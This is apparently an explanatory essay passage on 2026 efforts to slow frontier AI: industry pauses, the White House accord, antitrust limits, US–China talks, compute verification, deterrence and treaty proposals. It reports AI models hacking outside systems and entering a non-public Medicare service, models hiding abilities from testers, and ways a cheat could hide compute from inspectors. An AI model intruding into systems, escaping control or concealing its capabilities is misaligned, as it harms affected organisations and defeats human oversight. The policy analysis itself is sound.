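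Altman joined the call for a slowdown and told the UN Security Council that countries should adopt shared standards for frontier AI. President Trump did not join the call. In late September he agreed with Xi Jinping to share information about AI's dangers, but told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" because it was leading China by a lot.

On September 29 Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. (He had just ordered federal agencies to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence".) The companies were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip designer Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four layers of checks that companies training frontier models should have:

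- controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, and keep it from hacking into other systems
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator who checks them too
- an independent committee of the board that receives everyone's reports and makes sure the company fixes what they find

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The accord created no legal duties, but under it governments might eventually turn the measures into law. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president also preferred working with AI companies to regulating them. Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution"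 crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

None of the four layers limits how fast a company may develop AI, but they could help prevent accidents. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Under the accord, such warnings should reach an independent committee of the board, but nobody can penalize a company whose committee ignores them.

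### November's proposals

On November 30 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model. The company moved the start from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve the model's alignment and its security against theft. He said no incident had prompted the decision. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) adds that the company moved more than 100 technical employees from advancing its models to projects such as alignment.

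*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial". He reasons that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. The delay could therefore use up about half of a three-month lead over an American rival, and between an eighth and a quarter of a 6-to-12-month lead over China.

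Anthropic also began an experiment in slowing its own development. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that after training a model that "advances the frontier", the company will wait 14 days before using it in research to make future models more capable.

The effect of a two-week wait depends on how fast AI is improving itself. Suppose each generation of models helps to build the next. If a generation takes 90 days, adding a 14-day wait reduces the number of generations per year by about 13 percent. If AI systems ever cut that time to a single day, the same wait would allow about 24 generations a year instead of 365. The rule would therefore slow development only slightly now, but much more if AI began improving itself rapidly. Fourteen days may not be long enough to find a hidden problem, since one tester of GPT-4 said some of its dangerous abilities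 came to light only after two months.

Later the same day, Altman and Brockman published their own proposal, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They argue that competition drives progress and helps prevent a concentration of power, but that superintelligence still needs limits. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) summarizes their two principles. First, AI companies should agree on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people, with limits that loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve. Second, a developer should have to show that its safeguards are good enough to pass each threshold.

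One proposed shared measure is perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. A model that always gives the correct next word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10. If that probability rises to one in five, the perplexity falls to 5, so a lower number means better prediction. An agreed number could give companies the kind of known danger point that helped groups cooperate in the shared-fund experiments.

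But perplexity is a poor choice for that number. It does not measure skill at hacking or deception, and further training can improve those skills without improving the score. Language models also overtook people at predicting the next word years ago, so there is no obvious way to use the score to measure how far AI exceeds human intelligence in general.

Constantin notes that the proposal does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is harsh but fair as a description of the November text, which cannot restrain companies without a numerical limit and someone to check it.

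### How much did anyone slow down?

Set beside the year's releases, the restraint looks modest.

| Period in 2026 | Restraint | Continued progress |
|---|---|---|
| July to early September | OpenAI pauses frontier training, Anthropic pauses some of its own | OpenAI announces Astra |
| Late September | OpenAI pauses training again, six companies sign the accord | OpenAI unveils more independent AI agents |
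| October and November | Anthropic delays its next training run | Google DeepMind releases four models in seven weeks, Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 |

Anthropic released new models on November 9, three weeks before Amodei's essay about the delay. The delay could still be real, because companies finish the main training of a model well before they release it. A pause in autumn 2026 would show up as a gap in releases in 2027, so customers and investors had hardly felt any slowdown by December.

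The harm to the companies from pausing is also hard to measure. Altman and Brockman wrote that the September pause came "at a real competitive cost", and Lotz reports that both companies have acknowledged such costs, but neither claim comes with an independent estimate. The pauses do not seem to have deterred investors. Days after its second pause, OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. In late November Artificial Analysis still ranked models from Anthropic and OpenAI first and second in the world.

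The strict claim that competition rules out any restraint is therefore false. A company can stop for several weeks and remain a leader. No company has tested whether it could hold back for a year, or keep waiting while a rival overtook it. The models of racing discussed earlier predict some restraint here, since both companies that paused were near the front and could lose a little time without falling behind.

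The pauses and delays came from OpenAI and Anthropic. Google, Meta and xAI signed the accord, which included no request that they slow down, and Google had one of its busiest periods of the year. No Chinese developer signed. Anthropic had set a condition in June that the other frontier developers verifiably slow down too, and they had not met it.

### Whose interests does a slowdown serve?

Critics have questioned the companies' motives. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Basu reports that its leaked prospectus laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion while warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". A reputation for caution could reassure investors and regulators before the sale. One reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic might have finished pretraining some models and moved on to later stages of training, as it would have done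 anyway. Another replied that someone inside the company would expose a fake pause.

Self-interest is a weak explanation for the whole episode. A company about to sell shares is unlikely to impress investors by moving a hundred researchers off its next product. OpenAI went further and postponed its own stock listing until it could "make confident safety decisions", in Altman's words. But outsiders who haven't seen a company's schedule can't distinguish a delay that sets the company back from a natural break, which is a good argument for having evaluators inside the company.

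Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, quoted by Hardin (2026) in *White House working group on AI*, saw the White House's interest in testing models as a recognition that "Big Tech cannot self-regulate". This objection applies even to sincere companies, which may judge their own safety too generously. Another of StanislavKrym's readers defended Anthropic's refusal to stop alone by supposing that AI has an 80 percent chance of going well if Anthropic builds it quickly, and 60 percent if someone else does. Under those assumptions, stopping alone would lower the chance of a good outcome. But people at OpenAI or Google could assume the same about their own companies, and then nobody would stop.

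A slowdown can also protect whoever is ahead. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give frontier developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". A company in fifth place might reasonably take that to mean it would stay in fifth place. Of the two November proposals, a speed limit that applies equally to everyone preserves the distance between companies, while a ceiling on capability lets those behind catch up as the leader waits. The leader gives up more under a ceiling, so the others should find it easier to accept.

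### Why rivals can't just agree

In his first essay, Amodei wrote that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. The main obstacle in the United States is antitrust law. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts treat a pact to limit output as one of the most serious violations. Executives can go to prison for such a pact, and injured customers can sue for three times their losses. If OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agreed not to release stronger models for six months, a customer could argue that they had formed a cartel.

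Antitrust law might prohibit AI companies from agreeing to slow down, even if their aim is safety. In the 1970s a society of American engineers barred its members from discussing prices with customers who had not yet chosen an engineer. It argued that price competition would lead to shoddy work and endanger the public, a classic race to the bottom. The Supreme Court rejected that defense in 1978 because Congress had already decided in favor of competition, and judges were not free to decide that an industry would be safer without it.

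Approval from officials does not protect companies either. In 1940 the Supreme Court ruled against oil companies that had bought up surplus gasoline to support prices, although they said the government had known and approved. The White House accord therefore gives its signatories no general license to coordinate. Even a public offer to slow down carries some risk. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission accused Valassis, a printer of newspaper coupon inserts, of using a call with stock analysts to invite its only rival to end a price war. Regulators may well treat an offer made for safety differently, but a cautious lawyer would want to confirm that before the company made one.

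Antitrust law allows much of what the companies have done so far. One company may slow down on its own. Rivals may usually share safety research and develop technical standards together, since courts weigh the benefits against any harm to competition. They may also lobby together for regulation. An agreement about timing, which is what would change the race, carries the most legal risk.

Congress could pass an antitrust exemption for agreements on frontier AI safety. The Defense Production Act, which Pete Hegseth threatened to use against Anthropic, already lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements between companies for national defense and gives participants a defense against antitrust suits. Officials used it in 2020 to let companies coordinate supplies of medical equipment during the pandemic. To use it for an AI slowdown, they would have to argue that slowing AI counts as national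 defense, which would be difficult for an administration that believes developing AI quickly protects the country best.

Antitrust exemptions also carry dangers. The largest American carmakers agreed to share their research on equipment that reduced pollution, supposedly to speed it up. In 1969 the Justice Department accused them of conspiring for years to delay the equipment, and they settled without admitting guilt. An exemption for AI could become a cover for raising prices or shutting out newcomers. It would be safer if it covered only specified safety measures, required government officials to attend the companies' meetings and expired unless Congress renewed it. Even the Future of Life Institute, which wants AI development to slow down, asked the government in 2025 for strong antitrust enforcement in the industry.

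### How a law changes the game

A government can avoid the antitrust problem by setting the limits itself. Companies that obey the same law have not conspired, and none of them has to trust the others' promises.

Take the original prisoner's dilemma between developers A and B, and add a fine of 2 for rushing:

| | B is careful | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 2 |
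| **A rushes** | A gets 2, B gets 0 | A gets −1, B gets −1 |

Now A does better by being careful whatever B does. But if regulators catch only half of all violations, the average fine falls to 1, and A does no better by being careful than by rushing. The fine also has to be larger if falling behind is ruinous. If being the only careful company is worth −2 instead of 0, a fine of 2 produces an assurance game, and only a fine of more than 3 makes being careful the best choice whatever the other company does.

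Current fines are far below that scale. New York's maximum of $3 million means very little to a company worth more than $1 trillion. Licensing would be stronger, because a developer without a license could not train or sell its model. Drug companies work under such a system, so a company that skips clinical trials gains no lead over its rivals in the American market. The weakness of licensing is that regulators would depend heavily on the companies' own experts to decide what counts as safe.

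Liability deals directly with externalities by making companies pay for the harm they cause, but it works badly for the largest disasters. Suppose that rushing adds a 1 percent chance of a disaster costing $10 trillion. The expected cost to the world is $100 billion, but a company worth $1 trillion can lose at most $1 trillion, so its own expected loss is at most $10 billion. American law partly solves this for nuclear power by making the owners of all reactors share some of the cost of a serious accident at any one of them. That also gives each owner a reason to care how the others run their plants.

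Amodei wants a law that would require companies to assess their models' risks, submit to tests and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. These requirements would mostly reveal what companies are doing. The law would also restrain them by setting speed limits so that AI could not fully take over its own improvement, and by pacing progress at the frontier as a whole. He wants federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed. The White House's 2026 proposal would instead override state AI laws without creating any new regulator, according to AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. The proposal may not survive in that form, since Lotz reports growing calls for restrictions with the balance of power in Washington about to shift.

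A law could also bind companies that didn't volunteer to slow down, including foreign ones that want to sell to Americans, but it could not stop a Chinese company from training a model in China for Chinese customers or the Chinese military. If American models are 6 to 12 months ahead, as Amodei estimates, the United States would lose its lead if a law slowed them by more than that and China didn't slow down too. Amodei rejects a full halt partly for this reason, and supporters of a longer slowdown need to answer it.

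## What could restore cooperation between rival states?

A long slowdown in AI development would need the agreement of both the Chinese and US governments. By late November 2026 the two governments had agreed to keep talking and to warn each other about accidents, but neither had accepted a limit on how fast it develops AI.

### A year of summits

The first official US–China talks on AI took place in Geneva in May 2024, and the delegations were badly matched. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* notes that the Americans sent technical experts, while the Chinese team included political and foreign policy officials. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* suggests that China saw the talks mainly as a way to steady the whole relationship, as it had with climate talks, while the United States saw them as a way to manage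 a security risk. Later that year, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, the Geneva channel did not continue after the change of administration in Washington.

Trump and Xi agreed to restart government talks on AI when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) carries the Chinese foreign ministry's announcement, which gave no agenda for the talks. In mid-September, soon after Dario Amodei called for coordinated limits on the pace of AI, both governments rejected a slowdown.

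Xi's state visit to Washington later that month produced two concrete steps on AI. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) lists a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next round in November, and a communication channel for AI-related incidents. The White House announced the same steps, using Trump's preferred term "super intelligence", but did not define an incident, as Stan points out in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026). The two governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their militaries, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

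On November 10, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the next round to cover shared testing methods and a direct alert channel, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen on November 19, and their governments described the results differently. Bessent said they had agreed that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Trump told reporters that he and Xi had agreed to set safety rules together, according to Sputnik's *特朗普表示与习近平主席就制定人工智能领域的共同安全措施达成一致* (2026). The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), mentions neither agreement. It reports only that Xi said the two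 countries should communicate more about AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control.

It is unclear whether the separate November round took place. On November 24 Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described it as scheduled for that month, and neither government mentions it in its account of Shenzhen. The leaders' conversation may have replaced it. If Bessent described the military agreement correctly, it extends the 2024 understanding from nuclear weapons to other major military action. But neither country could easily tell whether an officer on the other side had studied an AI system's plan of attack or just pressed a button to approve it.

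### Why China suspects containment

In March 2023, five months after Washington introduced its main chip controls, Xi accused Western countries led by the United States of "containment, encirclement and suppression" of China. He was gentler at the White House in September 2026. *习近平同美国总统特朗普会谈* (李 and 颜, 2026) reports that he told Trump the two countries should each play to their strengths instead of guarding against each other.

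Washington continued to guard against China. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened the chip controls again, including for chips that Chinese customers rent in overseas data centers. The day after the meeting, Bessent said the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models was for American companies to keep their lead, AsiaOne reports. A Chinese official could reasonably conclude that an agreement to slow down would preserve that lead. That suspicion underlies a warning from an account linked to Chinese state television that safety talks could become another attempt to contain China.

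The suspicion is also convenient for a government that wants to catch up. Washington is suspicious too. Stan reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote after the September summit that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance" and rejected any "globalist scheme of control". Better access to chips is the most obvious offer the United States could make China in return for limits, but more chips would also help China develop AI faster. In *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026), the consultant George Chen thinks the two sides may prefer to build trust with something easier, such as farm trade.

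### Warnings and hotlines

A hotline is meant to keep one state from mistaking an accident for an attack. The American and Soviet governments could both accept one because it didn't limit what either could do. During the Cuban missile crisis, the Americans needed about 12 hours to receive and decode one long message from Khrushchev, and the two governments set up a direct link the next year. President Johnson used it in 1967, after Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*. He told Moscow that the American planes heading toward the fighting were going to help the ship.

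A hotline between rival states can be useful even if the other side sometimes lies. If AI agents from an American company broke into a Chinese power grid, Beijing would have to decide whether Washington had sent them. Suppose 20 percent of such break-ins are deliberate, and the United States sends a warning over the hotline after 90 percent of accidents but also sends a false one as cover for 30 percent of attacks. A break-in that comes with a warning then has only about an 8 percent chance of being deliberate, down from 20 percent.

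However, a break-in without a warning now has a 64 percent chance of being deliberate. Once a hotline exists, silence becomes alarming, even though the other government may not have heard about the accident yet. In June 2026 an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian Medicare statistics service. The Australian government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age. Governments with a hotline would therefore need domestic rules requiring companies to report incidents within hours.

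EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that neither government has said who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert. It also cites Christopher LaRoche's warning in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the two countries have no shared criteria for when to notify each other.

Communication channels also work only if both governments are willing to use them. China suspended climate talks and several military channels in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the U.S. House, visited Taiwan. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defense minister declined a call from his American counterpart. If Beijing still treats AI talks as one part of the wider relationship, it could cut them off during a crisis, when they are needed.

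Few people oppose an exchange of warnings between rival states. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) of Tsinghua University argues that practical cooperation should exist alongside competition. Kyle Chan of Brookings, quoted by EconoTimes, suggests starting with technical information that is not sensitive.

### What inspectors could check

A suspicious government will find it much harder to accept a limit on AI development, because it has to hold back without knowing for certain that its rival is doing the same. Most proposals for checking compliance focus on computing power, since chips and data centers are physical objects, while software is easy to copy.

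Take a ban on training any model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, the size at which California's frontier AI law begins to apply. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, manages roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations per second during training. The largest legal training run would therefore need:

10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds, or about 2.9 million chip-days

To finish in 90 days, a developer would need about 32,000 chips, which would use as much electricity as some 37,000 American homes. Inspectors would have to work through several steps to know that nobody had gone over the limit:

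1. **Count the chips.** One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, so inspectors could count new ones as they leave its factories. They would also need access to China's own factories. Chips already sold are harder to trace. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought about 140,000 advanced chips into China the year before, though the true number could have been anywhere from 10,000 to several hundred thousand.
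2. **Find the data centers.** Satellites can spot the largest ones from their size, power lines and cooling equipment. They can't see what the computers inside are doing, and they could easily miss a small site.
3. **Confirm where the chips are.** A chip can answer a coded message from a server whose location is known. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a reply within 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is no more than 1,000 kilometers away. Nvidia developed optional software for locating its chips in 2025, but this method works only if the owner cooperates.
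4. **Check what the chips are doing.** In 2023 the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips save occasional snapshots of the model they are training. The developer would hand over a record of the training, and inspectors would rerun random pieces of it to see whether they got the same snapshots. If 5 percent of the record were false, checking 60 random pieces would expose it about 95 percent of the time. This requires chips that even a government can't tamper with, and engineers have yet to show that they can build them.
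5. **Test the finished model.** Inspectors can measure many abilities, but a model may hide some of them, and a developer may hide the whole model.

The first three steps are at least partly feasible today. The last two, which would show whether anyone was breaking the agreement, depend on new technology or on the developer's honesty.

A cheat would probably try to hide a cluster of chips. If it hid 10,000 H100s, the forbidden training run would take about 290 days, giving spies and inspectors most of a year to find it. That time shrinks as training methods improve. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance was halving about every eight months. At that rate, in three years a developer could train an equally capable model in 90 days with about 1,400 chips, using no more power than an ordinary commercial data center.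 States would have to lower the limit every year or so to keep up, and might have to lower it faster if AI helps discover better methods.

Inspections also reveal secrets. An American company would worry that inspectors might steal its models. China would worry that a list of its chips and data centers could help Washington enforce its export controls or choose targets in a war. Nuclear inspectors have faced a similar problem. From 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked on equipment that could measure plutonium in a sealed container and show only a green or red light. Both countries would have to trust the machine, but they could keep their weapon designs secret. A similar device for AI might confirm that a training run was below the limit without showing anyone the model.

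Amodei supports verified agreements with China. The White House would probably oppose them, because an inspection body with access to American data centers would look much like the global governance that Kratsios rejects. China has also long resisted intrusive inspection of its nuclear forces.

### Threatening sabotage

Deterrence does not require rival states to trust each other. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that a state close to gaining AI dominance should expect its rivals to sabotage the project. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and think the superpowers are already in this position. A threatened state could start by spying, then use secret cyberattacks to spoil a training run, and bomb the data centers if those attacks failed. Each side would hold back because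 it knew that a serious bid for dominance would fail.

The states don't have to sign an agreement, so there is no promise to break. A state could still cheat by hiding its project or dispersing it until its rival could no longer stop it. That gives both sides a reason to bury their data centers, which would make any later agreement harder to verify.

States seem reluctant to carry out such threats against a major rival. In 1963 and 1964, American officials considered attacking China's nuclear facilities before it could build a bomb. They decided against it, even though China could not have retaliated with nuclear weapons. China tested its first bomb in October 1964. Attacks on weaker countries' nuclear programs have mostly just delayed them. The Stuxnet computer worm destroyed about 1,000 of Iran's uranium centrifuges around 2009, but Iran replaced them and continued enrichment. After Israel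 bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, Saddam Hussein moved his nuclear program into secret facilities and expanded it. AI would be even harder to set back, because a developer can keep copies of a model in several places.

The most serious objection is that deterrence could start the war it is supposed to prevent. A missile launch is easy to recognize, but no one knows what a bid for AI dominance would look like from outside. Suppose one in 20 large AI projects is such a bid, and intelligence agencies identify 90 percent of those but also raise the alarm over 10 percent of the harmless projects. About two-thirds of the alarms would be false, and acting on a false alarm could mean bombing a nuclear-armed state's property over an ordinary commercial model. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND criticized the proposal in 2025, partly because it could make a crisis more dangerous.

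Hendrycks and his colleagues argue that states already spy on and hack each other without going to war, so the milder kinds of sabotage might slow a rival's project at little risk. They also want governments to make clear in advance how they would respond, and companies to build data centers far from cities. These measures would limit the damage from an attack but would not help a government decide whether one was needed.

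### A treaty against superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support. The signers included the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist. The statement did not explain how to enforce the ban.

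The next month, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, published a draft treaty that did. The United States and China would lead it. Members would ban training runs above 10²⁴ calculations, a hundredth of the California threshold, and require monitoring of any cluster of more than 16 H100 chips. Sixteen of these chips would need about five years to reach the training limit, so an unmonitored cluster could do little harm. The draft would also restrict research into more efficient training, because each improvement would weaken a limit on chips.

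The draft treaty would require close monitoring of chips because a ban on training alone would be easy to escape. A country that kept a million H100 chips for medicine and business could leave the treaty and complete a training run of 10²⁶ calculations in about three days, or one ten times as large in a month. A government that feared this would have to stay ready to do the same.

Such a treaty also needs wide membership, since companies could otherwise move to countries that stay out. Members could make moving difficult by refusing to sell chips to non-members, much as the Montreal Protocol restricted trade in CFCs. A Dutch company, ASML, is the only supplier of the most advanced chipmaking machines, and South Korean companies make much of the memory that AI chips use. Refusing to sell chips would work less well against China, which is building its own chip industry.

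Punishing a member that cheats is harder. In 2003 North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and three years later it tested a bomb, despite heavy pressure from much stronger countries. The draft treaty would let members act against a violator's AI facilities as a last resort. Doing so against a nuclear power carries the same risk of war as deterrence, although a treaty with inspectors should produce fewer false alarms.

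Under a moratorium, a distrustful state would have to give up what might be a decisive weapon while its rival could be building one in secret. It might still agree out of self-interest, as in the model by Roussel and colleagues, if it thought a catastrophe was severe and likely enough. Neither the United States nor China, which would have to lead the treaty, has publicly taken that view. Trump spoke in Shenzhen against global regulation of superintelligence, according to ChinaTechNews' *Trump looks forward to 'historic' trilateral meeting with Xi, Putin* (2026). China proposed a world AI cooperation organization in 2025 to share the technology and coordinate its rules rather than stop it.

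### What other countries can do

Altman made his case for shared standards at the UN Security Council in September. The Council can impose sanctions that every UN member must obey, but the United States and China can each veto them. It could therefore help enforce a US-China agreement on other countries, but it could not force either of the two to keep it.

Britain is trying a less formal route through the G20, a group of major economies that includes the United States and China. It will hold the G20 presidency in 2027 and plans to use it to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. On November 30 Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for nations to agree that humans must always control AI, and warned that AI might soon be able to improve itself without human direction.

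The compact would require little of a state that distrusts its rivals, unless the independent checks turned out to be intrusive. The G20 cannot compel its members, so a country that broke its commitments would mainly risk embarrassment. Xi's call to keep AI under human control suggests that China could accept the general principle. The United States is harder to predict. Bessent has endorsed human control of military AI, but the United States has asked the G20 not to govern AI, Stan reports.

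Earlier declarations had mixed success. In November 2023, Britain persuaded the United States, China and 26 other signatories to acknowledge at Bletchley Park that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm. At the Paris summit in February 2025, China signed a broader declaration on AI, but the United States and Britain refused to.

Disclosure may be the most useful part of the compact. An escaped American or Chinese agent could cause damage in any country, as the Australian case shows. If G20 members agreed on what counts as an incident and how quickly to report it, the US–China channel would have the definition it lacks, and Beijing would have less reason to see that definition as an American ploy.

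A parliamentary committee asked for a dedicated British AI law in September, but Burnham has indicated that international principles should come first. Britain does not have to wait for Washington and Beijing on everything. Even without a G20 agreement, Parliament could require Google DeepMind, which is headquartered in London, to report incidents and admit independent inspectors.
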